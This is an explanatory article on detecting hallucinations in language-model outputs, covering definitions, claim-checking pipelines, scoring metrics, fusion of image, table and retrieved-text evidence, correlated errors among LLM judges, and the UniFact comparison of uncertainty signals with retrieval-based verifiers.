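# Using images, structured data and retrieved documents to detect hallucinations in language-model outputs

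## Hallucinations, sources and how a detector is scored

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment. The result is usually fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers call a statement in a model's output a hallucination when the model's input does not support it or when it is factually false. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how the term's meaning changed. In machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. It later referred to summaries with unsupported passages, and it now loosely means any fluent falsehood.

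A hallucination detector labels or scores each claim in an output, each stretch of text, or the whole answer according to whether it is hallucinated. Some detectors compare the output with a source, such as a photograph, a table, a document from a search engine or a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object). Others measure the model itself, for instance the probability it assigned to its own words. Developers who combine several of these sources or measurements often report better detection scores. The gain may come from a second kind of source catching errors that the first one misses, or from a stronger model, more computation or an easier test. Telling these apart requires careful definitions and some arithmetic.

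### Unfaithful claims and false claims

A faithfulness error is a claim that the model's input does not support. A factual error is a claim that is false. Many bad claims are both, but some are only one or the other.

Suppose a user asks a model to describe a daytime photograph of the Eiffel Tower, and the model writes that the tower glitters with lights after dark. The statement is true, but it is a faithfulness error because the photograph does not show it. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a text example in which the supplied passage dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful. Answering 2001 would have been faithful but wrong. A detector that compares answers with the passage will flag the correct answer and pass the wrong one. Whether that is a fault depends on the task, since someone who wants a summary needs to know what the passage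 contains, including its mistakes.

To handle this, Liu and colleagues require evaluators to state what they take as the reference for truth, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown against that reference.

Definitions of hallucination differ on whether to include unsupported additions. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail absent from the reference text. The detail may well be accurate. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the claim is unknown and therefore not a hallucination. Research on summaries has long counted such additions as hallucinations because the input does not support them. This broader definition suits tests of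 faithfulness, where the input is the only evidence. It would be a mistake to use it for factual errors, since a detail missing from one article can still be true.

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, make the same two kinds of error. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as a faithfulness error when a model calls apples in a picture peaches, and as a factual error when a model mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. Finer categories are less settled. Chen and colleagues classify a wrong number of objects as an object error, while *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as an attribute error. A score for "attribute hallucinations" in one study may therefore include mistakes that another study puts in a different category.

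### A bridge and three sources

In a hypothetical example, a language model writes about a fictional bridge, "The Aldermere Bridge has two towers, carries 60,000 vehicles a day and opened in 1931." To verify these three claims, a checker has a photograph of the whole bridge, a table of traffic counts and an article that a search engine returned.

| Claim | Photograph | Traffic table | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
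| Two towers | Two towers: supported | Not enough information | Not enough information |
| 60,000 vehicles a day | Not enough information | 41,200 a day: contradicted | Not enough information |
| Opened in 1931 | Not enough information | Not enough information | Opened in 1931: supported |

A source's coverage is the share of claims on which it has any bearing. Each of these sources covers one of the three claims. A checker with only the photograph and the article would find two supported claims and no contradictions, so it would miss the one error in the answer. Real sources can overlap or give only partial evidence. The article might also mention the towers, and a photograph that cuts off one end of the bridge would show only that there are at least two towers.

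People would call this "multi-modal" checking, but the term has two meanings. A modality is the form in which a source carries information: text, image, video, audio or structured data such as tables. "Multi-modal" can mean that the model's input has several modalities, as when a user uploads a photograph and asks about it, and the detector tests whether the text matches the image. It can also mean that the checker's evidence has several modalities, even if the user typed a plain question and the model never received an image. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2023) note in *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* that fact-checkers use the word when the claim, the evidence or both involve different or multiple modalities.

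They also annotated 9,255 claims from published fact-checks and found that 28.68% contained non-text material, mostly images, or needed it for verification. People circulated these claims, so the figure does not carry over to what language models write.

This ambiguity affects how results should be interpreted. A detector that compares a caption with its image is multi-modal in the input sense, but it may use only one source of evidence, so its success does not show that adding a second kind of source helps.

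### From an answer to a verdict

Most claim-checking systems follow roughly the same route, though some skip steps or merge them.

The system first splits the output into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can judge true or false on their own. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) showed that sentences are too coarse, because a ChatGPT sentence in their biographies held 4.4 pieces of information on average and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. But there is no agreed way to split. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method produced 20.2 claims per biography and another 32.9, so a single mistake would be about 5% of the claims under the first method and 3% under the second. Splitting can also make a claim impossible to check or change its meaning. "It opened in 1931" can't be checked until the system replaces "it" with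 the name of the bridge, and Liu and colleagues warn against turning "X is likely true" into "X is true".

The next step is to choose a source for each claim and search it for evidence. In *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a vision-language model to choose the tools and write a query for each. For a claim about the colour of an athlete's uniform, the model uses an object detector to locate athletes and uniforms, and itself answers a question about the colour. It does not use web search or the tool that reads text in images. For the bridge, a sensible choice is to check the tower count against the photograph and the traffic figure against the table, because the photograph can't confirm the traffic figure.

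The system then judges the claim against the evidence. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims labeled supported, refuted, or not enough information. The last label applies when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim, but the line between it and "refuted" depends on the annotation rules. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, *FEVER* told annotators to choose not enough information, since a person can hold two citizenships. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset that added tables to the evidence, had annotators ask whether the claim would have misled them. Under that test, the same evidence refutes the claim.

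Many benchmarks then drop the third label. *TRUE* (2022) counts both refuted claims and claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes as inconsistent with the evidence. This works for checking a summary against its source document. In the bridge example, if the photograph were the only source, this rule would mark the correct opening year as a hallucination.

A correct label does not prove that the system used the evidence. The best version of the 2018 baseline from Thorne and colleagues labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. Its score fell to 31.87% when a verdict of supported or refuted also had to come with the right evidence sentences.

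In the last step, when several sources bear on one claim, a fusion rule combines their signals into a single verdict. The rule has to specify in advance how to handle conflicts, such as the article and the table giving different traffic figures. The detector may then combine the verdicts on separate claims into one label for the answer.

### Internal signals and external evidence

Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, write the score of a detector in a form general enough to cover nearly all of these systems:

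score = D(y, x, F, E)

Here y is the output, x is the input, F stands for internal signals and E for retrieved external evidence. D is whatever function the developers chose, from a simple threshold to another language model. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the output is more likely to contain a hallucination. Few detectors use all four terms. Classical fact-checking needs only y and E, because it doesn't matter who or what wrote the claim. Su and colleagues observe that most hallucination detectors rely on F and rarely use E.

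In this notation, a photograph the user uploaded is part of x, and one the checker fetched is part of E. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for the question and places them in the model's input, so they are also part of x. All of this information comes from outside the model, and it serves as external evidence when a detector checks claims against it.

Internal signals are measurements of the model, such as how widely it spread its probability over possible next words, how strongly it attended to each part of the input, or the activations inside its layers. A detector needs access to the model's workings to read these signals, but it can check whether repeated answers agree just by asking the same question again. If five runs all give 1931 as the opening year but put the traffic at 60,000, 45,000, 72,000, 38,000 and 55,000, the traffic figure looks like a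 guess.

Every claim the model writes comes with some kind of internal signal, so coverage is hardly a problem, but these signals are only indirect evidence about the world. A model that absorbed an outdated traffic count in training may repeat the figure 60,000 five times and give it high probability each time. Alansari and Luqman note that uncertainty-based methods often fail on confident mistakes like this, and that retrieval-based methods depend heavily on the quality of the external knowledge. A table for the wrong year, for example, would also mislead a detector.

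### Counting hits and misses

To score a detector, researchers run it on claims with known labels. In the invented example below, four of the ten claims are hallucinations. The detector flags every claim that scores 0.5 or more.

| Claim | True label | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hallucinated | 0.95 | Yes |
| 2 | Hallucinated | 0.80 | Yes |
| 3 | Sound | 0.70 | Yes |
| 4 | Hallucinated | 0.60 | Yes |
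| 5 | Sound | 0.55 | Yes |
| 6 | Sound | 0.40 | No |
| 7 | Hallucinated | 0.30 | No |
| 8 | Sound | 0.20 | No |
| 9 | Sound | 0.10 | No |
| 10 | Sound | 0.05 | No |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are hallucinations. The detector flagged five and was right about three, so precision is 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of hallucinations that it flagged, 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

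F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 of only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.55. Large gaps between precision and recall do occur in practice. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on image-to-text outputs, Google's Gemini had a precision of 83% and a recall of 42% when it judged claims without tools or worked examples.

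F1 for hallucinations does not measure how well the detector recognises sound claims. Macro-F1 averages it with the F1 for sound claims. The detector left five claims unflagged, and four of them were sound, so precision for sound claims is 4/5 = 0.80. There were six sound claims, so recall is 4/6 = 0.67. F1 for sound claims is therefore 0.73. Averaging this with the hallucination F1 of 0.67 gives a macro-F1 of 0.70.

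Averaging the F1 scores for hallucinations and sound claims penalizes a detector that flags everything. On these ten claims, such a detector has a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.57 for hallucinations. On a test where eight claims in ten are hallucinations, that F1 rises to 0.89. Its F1 for sound claims is zero on both tests, which lowers macro-F1 to 0.29 and 0.44. Two F1 scores from tests with different shares of hallucinations are therefore hard to compare.

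F1 also depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 flags claims 6 and 7 as well, which raises F1 for hallucinations from 0.67 to 0.73 with no change to the detector. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound claim, with ties counting half. Four hallucinations and six sound claims make 24 pairs, and the hallucination has the higher score in 20 of them, so AUC is 20/24 = 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the share of hallucinations. However, a user cannot tell from a good AUC where to put the threshold.

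All of these measures can overstate the performance of a detector that skips hard cases. If the traffic table were the only source and the evaluators scored only the claims it covers, the detector would get a perfect result on the bridge example from one claim in three. Evaluators should therefore report coverage alongside accuracy.

Errors in the labels also affect detectors' scores. Fleiss' kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would give, with 1 as perfect agreement. It was 0.68 for Thorne and colleagues' labels and 0.82 for Chen and colleagues'. A difference of a point or two between detectors means little if the annotators disagree on a larger share of the claims.

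### Spans, claims and whole answers

The unit of scoring can be smaller or larger than a claim. Span scoring measures how well a detector picks out the wrong words. In the bridge answer, the hallucinated span is "60,000", so a detector that marks the entire sentence finds the error but also marks many correct words. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that RAGTruth, a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation, has word-level labels. Span labels are useful to an editor who wants to fix a text, but claim labels work better when searching for evidence, because "60,000" can't be looked up without the rest of the claim.

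Under the usual rule for whole answers, one hallucinated claim makes the whole answer hallucinated. Chen and colleagues labelled their benchmark this way, and Liu and colleagues build the rule into their definition. An answer asserts all its claims together, and a conjunction is false if any part of it is false. The bridge answer therefore fails, although two of its three claims are correct. The rule is also practical, since a reader who gets no further detail cannot tell which of the three claims to distrust.

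Strict scoring penalizes long answers, because a single wrong fact makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied contained 34.7 facts on average. If each fact had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 30% of biographies that long would count as hallucinated. Strict scoring also ignores how much of an answer is supported. Min and colleagues show two answers, one with 66.7% of its facts supported and one with 10%, and both would score zero. They instead report the percentage of supported facts. This measure treats every fact as equally important, so a wrong birthplace counts as much as a wrong drug dose.

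The same detector can also score differently depending on the unit being scored. Chen and colleagues scored their tool-using system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4V, on single claims and on segments. A segment is a stretch of an answer that may contain several claims, and it counts as hallucinated if any of them is. On image-to-text outputs, F1 for hallucinations was 83.9 by claim and 89.0 by segment, while F1 for items without hallucinations fell from 79.4 to 74.4. The published precision and recall imply that about 55% of the claims and 68% of the segments were hallucinated. Flagging every item as a hallucination would therefore have given an F1 for hallucinations of about 71 on the claims and 81 on the segments.

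## Why a second source can help, and when it cannot

A second check on a claim is useful if it catches hallucinations the first check misses and does not raise too many false alarms. Doctors face the same problem when they order a second test for a disease, and medical statisticians have worked out most of the arithmetic.

### What a second flag adds

In an invented example, a language model writes 1,000 claims, and 200 of them are hallucinated. A text check compares each claim with a retrieved article and flags 70% of the hallucinations and 10% of the sound claims. An image check compares each claim with a photograph and flags 60% of the hallucinations and 15% of the sound claims.

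The text check therefore flags 140 hallucinations and 80 sound claims, so a flagged claim has a 140/220 = 64% chance of being hallucinated.

Likelihood ratios make it easy to add the second check. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the probability of a flag on a hallucinated claim divided by the probability of a flag on a sound one. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, which applies the idea to medical screening, notes that a result with a ratio close to 1 hardly changes the odds. The ratio is 0.70/0.10 = 7 for the text check and 0.60/0.15 = 4 for the image check. Before any check, the odds of hallucination are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and each flag multiplies them by its ratio:

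- after a text flag: 0.25 × 7 = 1.75, which is a chance of 1.75/2.75 = 64%
- after both flags: 0.25 × 7 × 4 = 7, which is a chance of 7/8 = 87.5%

A missing flag is also evidence. If the text check flags a claim but the image check does not, the ratio is 0.40/0.85 = 0.47, and the chance falls from 64% to 45%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the checks are conditionally independent. Among hallucinated claims, the image check must catch 60% whether or not the text check caught the claim. Among correct claims, its false alarm rate must likewise be the same whether or not the text check raised a false alarm. If the second check instead repeats the first, for instance because it uses a copy of the same article on another website, it will flag every claim that the first check flagged. Its flag then has a ratio of 1, and the chance that the claim is hallucinated stays at 64%.

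Most real pairs of checks fall in between. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives the formula for this case. The share of hallucinations that both checks flag is the product of their recalls plus a covariance term, which is positive when the checks tend to catch the same cases. A similar term applies to false alarms. In the example, if the two checks have a correlation of 0.2 within the hallucinated claims and within the sound ones, a claim that both flag has a 76% chance of being a hallucination. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 66%, hardly more than with the text flag alone.

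Positive dependence also makes the second check less sensitive on the cases that the first one missed, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* points out. If the checks are independent, the image check catches 60% of the hallucinations that the text check missed. This share falls to 45% at a correlation of 0.2 and 23% at 0.5. Developers with labelled claims can measure it directly, and it is a better measure of a second source's value than the source's overall accuracy.

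### Flagging on either check or on both

The simplest fusion rules flag a claim if either check flags it, or only if both do. With independent checks, the example gives these results:

| Rule | Hallucinations flagged | Sound claims flagged | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text check alone | 140 | 80 | 70% | 64% | 0.67 |
| Image check alone | 120 | 120 | 60% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Either flags | 176 | 188 | 88% | 48% | 0.62 |
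| Both flag | 84 | 12 | 42% | 87.5% | 0.57 |

The text check alone has the best F1, even though the image check is independent of it and far better than guessing. The "either flags" rule finds 36 more hallucinations than the text check but adds 108 false alarms. The "both flag" rule removes most false alarms but misses more than half of the hallucinations.

The image check still adds information. Suppose claims with both flags are ranked first, followed by those with only a text flag, those with only an image flag, and those with none. This ranking has an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the text check alone. An editor with time to review 96 claims would find 84 hallucinations among those that both checks flagged, but about 61 in a random 96 of those that the text check flagged.

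These results depend on how the errors overlap. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, show how to bound them when the overlap is unknown. In the example, the recall of "either flags" could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. Overlap can help, though. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed*, note that "either flags" raises fewer false alarms when the two tests tend to raise them on the same healthy patients.

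Real signals can miss many of the same hallucinations. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested both rules on two uncertainty signals from one vision-language model, with recalls of 88.5% and 90.6%. The "either flags" rule reached a recall of 92.4%, compared with the roughly 99% expected if the signals had missed hallucinations independently. Its F1 was 0.923, compared with 0.914 for the better signal.

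A cascade uses the result of the first check to decide which claims get the second. Böttcher and colleagues show that this gives the same recall and the same false alarms as running both checks on every claim. Under "both flag", the image check runs only on the 220 claims that the text check flagged, for a total of 1,220 checks instead of 2,000. Under "either flags", it runs on the 780 unflagged claims, for a total of 1,780. Another version runs the second check only on claims where the first is unsure. This assumes that the first check's confident verdicts are reliable, because the second check never runs on those claims.

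### When a source does not cover the claim

So far the photograph has had some bearing on every claim. Suppose instead that it covers only 30% of them, and that hallucinations are equally common among covered and uncovered claims. The text check misses 30% of the hallucinations, the photograph covers 30% of those, and the image check catches 60% of the ones it covers. The recall of "either flags" is then

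0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.754

or about 75%, down from 88%. Even a perfect image check would only bring recall to 79%. At this coverage, developers would gain more from finding photographs for more claims than from improving how the check reads them.

For the other 70% of claims, the right verdict is "not enough information", and a fusion rule must not treat this as a contradiction. If the image check flagged every claim that the photograph doesn't cover, the "either flags" rule would reach 96% recall, but only 24% of the flagged claims would be hallucinated, compared with 20% of claims picked at random.

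A source that doesn't cover a claim should normally have a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the estimated chance of hallucination. But a failed search is sometimes informative. If a model invents a court case, a search of a complete register of cases will find nothing. Suppose instead that a search finds nothing for 80% of hallucinated claims and 60% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33, which raises a 20% chance of hallucination to 25%. This result is worth recording, but it is much weaker evidence than a source that contradicts the claim.

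Language models can overpredict contradictions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models label 1,000 pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction, which roughly match supported, not enough information and refuted. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. Wrongly choosing contradiction accounted for 51% of the errors on those pairs, although only 16.5% of all the pairs were contradictions.

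### Averages, votes and learned weights

Many detectors produce a score rather than a flag, and developers often average the scores. In the example, the chance of hallucination is 64% given only a text flag and 50% given only an image flag. The average is 57%, lower than the text flag alone gives, but the two flags together should give 87.5% if they are independent. Averaging makes sense for two noisy readings of the same evidence. Independent pieces of evidence should reinforce each other, as they do when likelihood ratios are multiplied.

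Averaging does rank the claims correctly here, so it can work well once developers have tuned the threshold. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports an example from a different task, detecting AI-generated images. Averaging several detectors' scores gave an AUC of 0.99 but an accuracy of only 87%. Taking the highest score, equivalent to "either flags", gave an accuracy of 72%, because one detector raised 396 false alarms and a single high score was enough to flag an image. A learned rule reached about 95%.

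A majority vote assumes that the voters are independent, better than chance and about equally good. Three independent checks that are each right 70% of the time give a majority that is right 78% of the time. A vote also needs a rule for sources that don't address the claim. In the bridge example, only the traffic table contradicted the figure of 60,000 vehicles a day. If the photograph and the article each counted as a vote that nothing was wrong, they would outvote the one source with relevant evidence.

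Learned fusion uses labelled claims to fit a weight for each signal. Logistic regression, a common choice, adds up the weighted signals and converts the sum into a probability. It can learn that one signal is more reliable than another or that two signals are near-duplicates. It assumes that new claims resemble the labelled ones. Fanshawe and colleagues note that such methods generally need a result from every test on every case. The training data therefore has to include claims with missing signals. *Fusion Under Component Failure* found that a model's built-in handling of missing inputs did harm when the training data had no gaps.

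Learned fusion has had mixed results in hallucination detection. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression over several internal signals beat each signal alone. In *EnsemHalDet* (2026), stacking, which trains a second model on the outputs of the first ones, was usually better than averaging. But *PARALLAX* (2026) found that stacking four detectors lowered the detection score by 0.031 on TruthfulQA and 0.062 on RAGTruth, two tests with freshly generated answers. Stacking raised the score by 0.041 on HaluBench, where single detectors already scored at least 0.91. *PARALLAX* suggests that stacking amplifies noise when the detectors are weak. The four detectors also used the same hidden states from the model, so they were not separate sources.

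When developers add signals and change the model at the same time, some of the improvement may come from the model. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), no single type of signal had an AUC above 0.641, and the combined system reached 0.840. The combined system also modelled the order of the words, and it beat classifiers that judged each word separately by 11 points. About half of the 20-point gain may therefore come from the better model.

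### Sources that disagree

Suppose the article about the bridge gives 60,000 vehicles a day and the traffic table gives 41,200. The first step is to check whether the figures conflict. The article may date from 2015 and the table from last year, or one may count both directions and the other only one. If the dates differ, the table is better evidence for a claim about current traffic and the article for a claim about 2015, so a rule that always prefers the newest source would be wrong.

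If both sources report the same quantity for the same year, their reliability matters. Suppose past checks show that the table contradicts false claims 12 times as often as true ones, while the article supports true claims three times as often as false ones. Together, the table's contradiction and the article's support give a ratio of 12/3 = 4 in favor of hallucination, which raises its probability from 20% to 50%. The detector should then show the user both figures, because a plain verdict of "supported" or "refuted" would hide the uncertainty. Going by the majority of sources would be even worse if ten websites had copied the article, since ten copies provide about as much evidence as one.

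Reliability and date only settle factual errors. In a summary of the article, "60,000" is faithful whatever the table shows.

### Claims that need two sources at once

Some errors can be found only by combining sources. Suppose a model writes, "Each lane of the bridge carries about 20,000 vehicles a day." A photograph of the bridge shows four lanes but no traffic figures. A table gives the bridge's traffic as 41,200 vehicles a day but doesn't give the number of lanes, and the claim would be correct if there were two. A check against either source alone should therefore return "not enough information". With both sources, a checker can divide 41,200 by four, get 10,300 and refute the claim.

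Partial information decomposition is a mathematical way to describe such cases. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, use it to split the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ give about a label Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Here Y would be whether the claim is hallucinated. R is redundant information, which either source gives alone, such as the opening year if both the article and the table list it. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each source. S is synergistic information, which appears only when the sources are combined.

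Liang and colleagues isolate synergy by considering every hypothetical distribution in which each source keeps its own relationship to the label but the way the two sources occur together can vary. Synergy is the actual total information minus the smallest total among these distributions. The lane claim can be adapted to show pure synergy. Suppose the bridge has two or four lanes and carries 41,200 or 82,400 vehicles a day, with all four combinations equally likely. The claim is true for two lanes with the lower figure and for four lanes with the higher one. Either source alone leaves a 50% chance that the claim is true, but both together determine whether it is, so S is 1 bit and the other three terms are zero.

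Such claims limit what a fusion rule can do. A rule that receives only two verdicts of "not enough information" can't recover the lane count or the traffic figure. Liang and colleagues found a related weakness in trained models. On synthetic data that required synergy, models that add up separate predictions reached 66% accuracy, and models trained to make the predictions agree reached 63%. A model that multiplies the features of the two inputs reached 74%. They also estimated that synergy made up 75% of the information in VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images. The designers of VQA 2.0 paired the same question with different images so that neither was enough alone, so ordinary claims may need synergy much less often.

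The decomposition also affects how to read ablations. When Liang and colleagues removed one input, the drop in performance had a correlation of 0.8 with the amount of unique information the model had drawn from that input. Where there was almost no unique information, the drop followed synergy, and redundancy made no difference. A source whose removal causes no drop may therefore be redundant, even if it is informative on its own.

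The obvious way to use synergy is to give all the evidence to one judge, usually a large language or vision-language model. The judge can do the division in the lane example and detect that two sources cover different years. This approach assumes that the judge reads every source correctly and relies on the sources rather than on what it learned in training. If it miscounts the lanes, no separate verdict can reveal the mistake.

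### Second checks that add little

A system could also generate an image from the model's answer and compare the two, but this adds no new evidence about the world. If the answer gives the bridge two towers, the image generator will draw two towers whether or not the real bridge has them, so agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. A generator trained on photographs of a famous bridge may draw it correctly despite the answer, but then the evidence comes from what another model learned in training. The image can still expose an inconsistency within the answer, because no picture can match both a sentence that describes two towers and another that describes a single central tower.

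Asking a second language model is a more common check, but it works well only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for the company.

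This matters for judges. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias with a measure of similarity that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

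Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Correcting for it is necessary because two good models often agree simply by both being right. Nine judges graded answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions, and they gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, since better models are more similar to good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained when accuracy was held constant. Goel and colleagues also found that errors among 130 models became more alike as capability increased.

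Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better, and used a standard formula to estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five small open-weight models, each run with two prompts, served as ten judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

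These three studies did not give the judges a source to check against, but Kohli's experiment suggests that doing so does not make their errors more independent. All nine models had the relevant text, yet their votes were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, about the same as the best single model at 71.8%. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and better ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) likewise found that none of its three ensembles of language models beat the best single model at detecting hallucinations, and suggests correlated errors as the reason.

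All of these panels use more readers of the same article rather than a second source, so even perfectly independent readers would repeat an error in it. Choosing very different readers does make their errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were wrong more often, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves.

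## Retrieved documents combined with the model's own uncertainty

Judges that read the same article tend to make the same mistakes. Checking an answer against retrieved documents and measuring the model's uncertainty about it should share fewer mistakes, since one depends on what a search finds and the other on what the model learned in training. Su and colleagues tested whether combining them catches more errors. Their framework, UniFact, has a language model answer factual questions, then checks the new answers with both internal detectors, which use only the model's internal signals, and verifiers, which retrieve documents. Older benchmarks could not support this comparison. FEVER, for example, is a fixed list of claims, with no token probabilities to measure.

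### Turning uncertainty into a score

Before each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token v in its vocabulary. The entropy of this distribution measures how widely the model spread its probability:

Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Suppose the next token is the year the bridge opened. If the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.9 and 1932 a probability of 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 (using natural logarithms). If it gives four years a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39.

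Length-normalised predictive entropy averages this over the T tokens of an answer:

LNPE = (1/T) Σ Hₜ

Another version, length-normalized predictive entropy (LNPE), divides the negative log-probability of each sampled answer by its number of tokens, then averages over the samples. Without the division, long answers would get high scores just for being long. But averaging over tokens can hide a doubtful fact. If nine tokens out of ten are certain and the other, a year, is a four-way guess, LNPE is only 0.14.

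SelfCheckGPT (2023) measures agreement between samples by generating several more answers and checking whether they support the claims in the first one. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple version of this score, the share of samples that disagree with the original answer. In the bridge example, five runs gave five different traffic figures, so the score is 1 because the other four all disagree with the first. The opening year scores 0 because none of them disagree with the first.

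Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures the entropy over the groups. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), two answers belong to the same group only if an entailment model finds that each implies the other. "The bridge opened in 1931" and "1931 was the year the bridge opened" therefore go together. "The bridge opened in the early 1930s" follows from both but implies neither, so it gets its own group. The score adds up the probability p_c of each group c and computes

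SE = −Σ p_c log p_c

If four of five equally weighted answers give 1931 and the fifth gives 1932, SE is 0.50. Five different years would give 1.61.

### The UniFact test

Su and colleagues took 500 questions from each of six question sets. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA mostly contain questions about single facts. Two comparison sets, from 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, contain questions such as which of two bands formed first. The last set, also from 2WikiMultihopQA, contains "bridge" questions that link two facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered each question in at most 30 tokens, giving 12 tests of 500 answers each. According to the main text, the models always chose the most likely token, but the appendix describes random sampling.

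The four verifiers searched 21 million Wikipedia passages of about 100 words each. They used BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Two verifiers searched with the question alone and two with the question plus the answer. In each pair, one verifier passed the top three passages to Qwen2.5-32B, and the other passed them to BERT, a much smaller model that Su and colleagues trained for the task. The researchers compared the verifiers with 13 internal detectors.

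An automatic judge with access to the reference answer and supporting passages labelled each answer as sound or hallucinated. Four students checked 1,602 of the labels and agreed with 97.4% of the "hallucination" labels and 99.0% of the others. The judge was also Qwen2.5-32B, and the BERT verifiers learned from its labels, so they could share some of its mistakes. Any advantage this gave the verifiers is probably small, because the students agreed with nearly all the labels they checked.

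Neither internal detectors nor verifiers did better overall. The best internal detector beat the best verifier on four of six question sets for Llama and three of six for Qwen. This comparison somewhat favours the internal detectors because there were more of them to choose from.

### Where each approach fails

A verifier can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones when the search finds no relevant passage. In one such case from UniFact, a model correctly named Taylor Momsen as the actress who played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 Grinch film, but the verifier labelled the answer a hallucination. In another, a model named the wrong composers for the theme from "S.W.A.T." and the verifier accepted the answer. When given a relevant passage, the verifier classified both answers correctly.

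Adding the answer to the search query can help find such a passage. Su and colleagues report that this consistently improved detection, but it raised AUC for the Qwen verifier in 9 of 12 tests and for the BERT verifier in only 6.

Internal detectors can mistake varied phrasing for uncertainty. In one case, a model correctly answered that Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation and added a sentence about the band's history. There are many ways to write such a sentence, so the entropy was high and the detectors raised a false alarm. Alansari and Luqman also note that methods based on token probability or entropy tend to flag too many claims.

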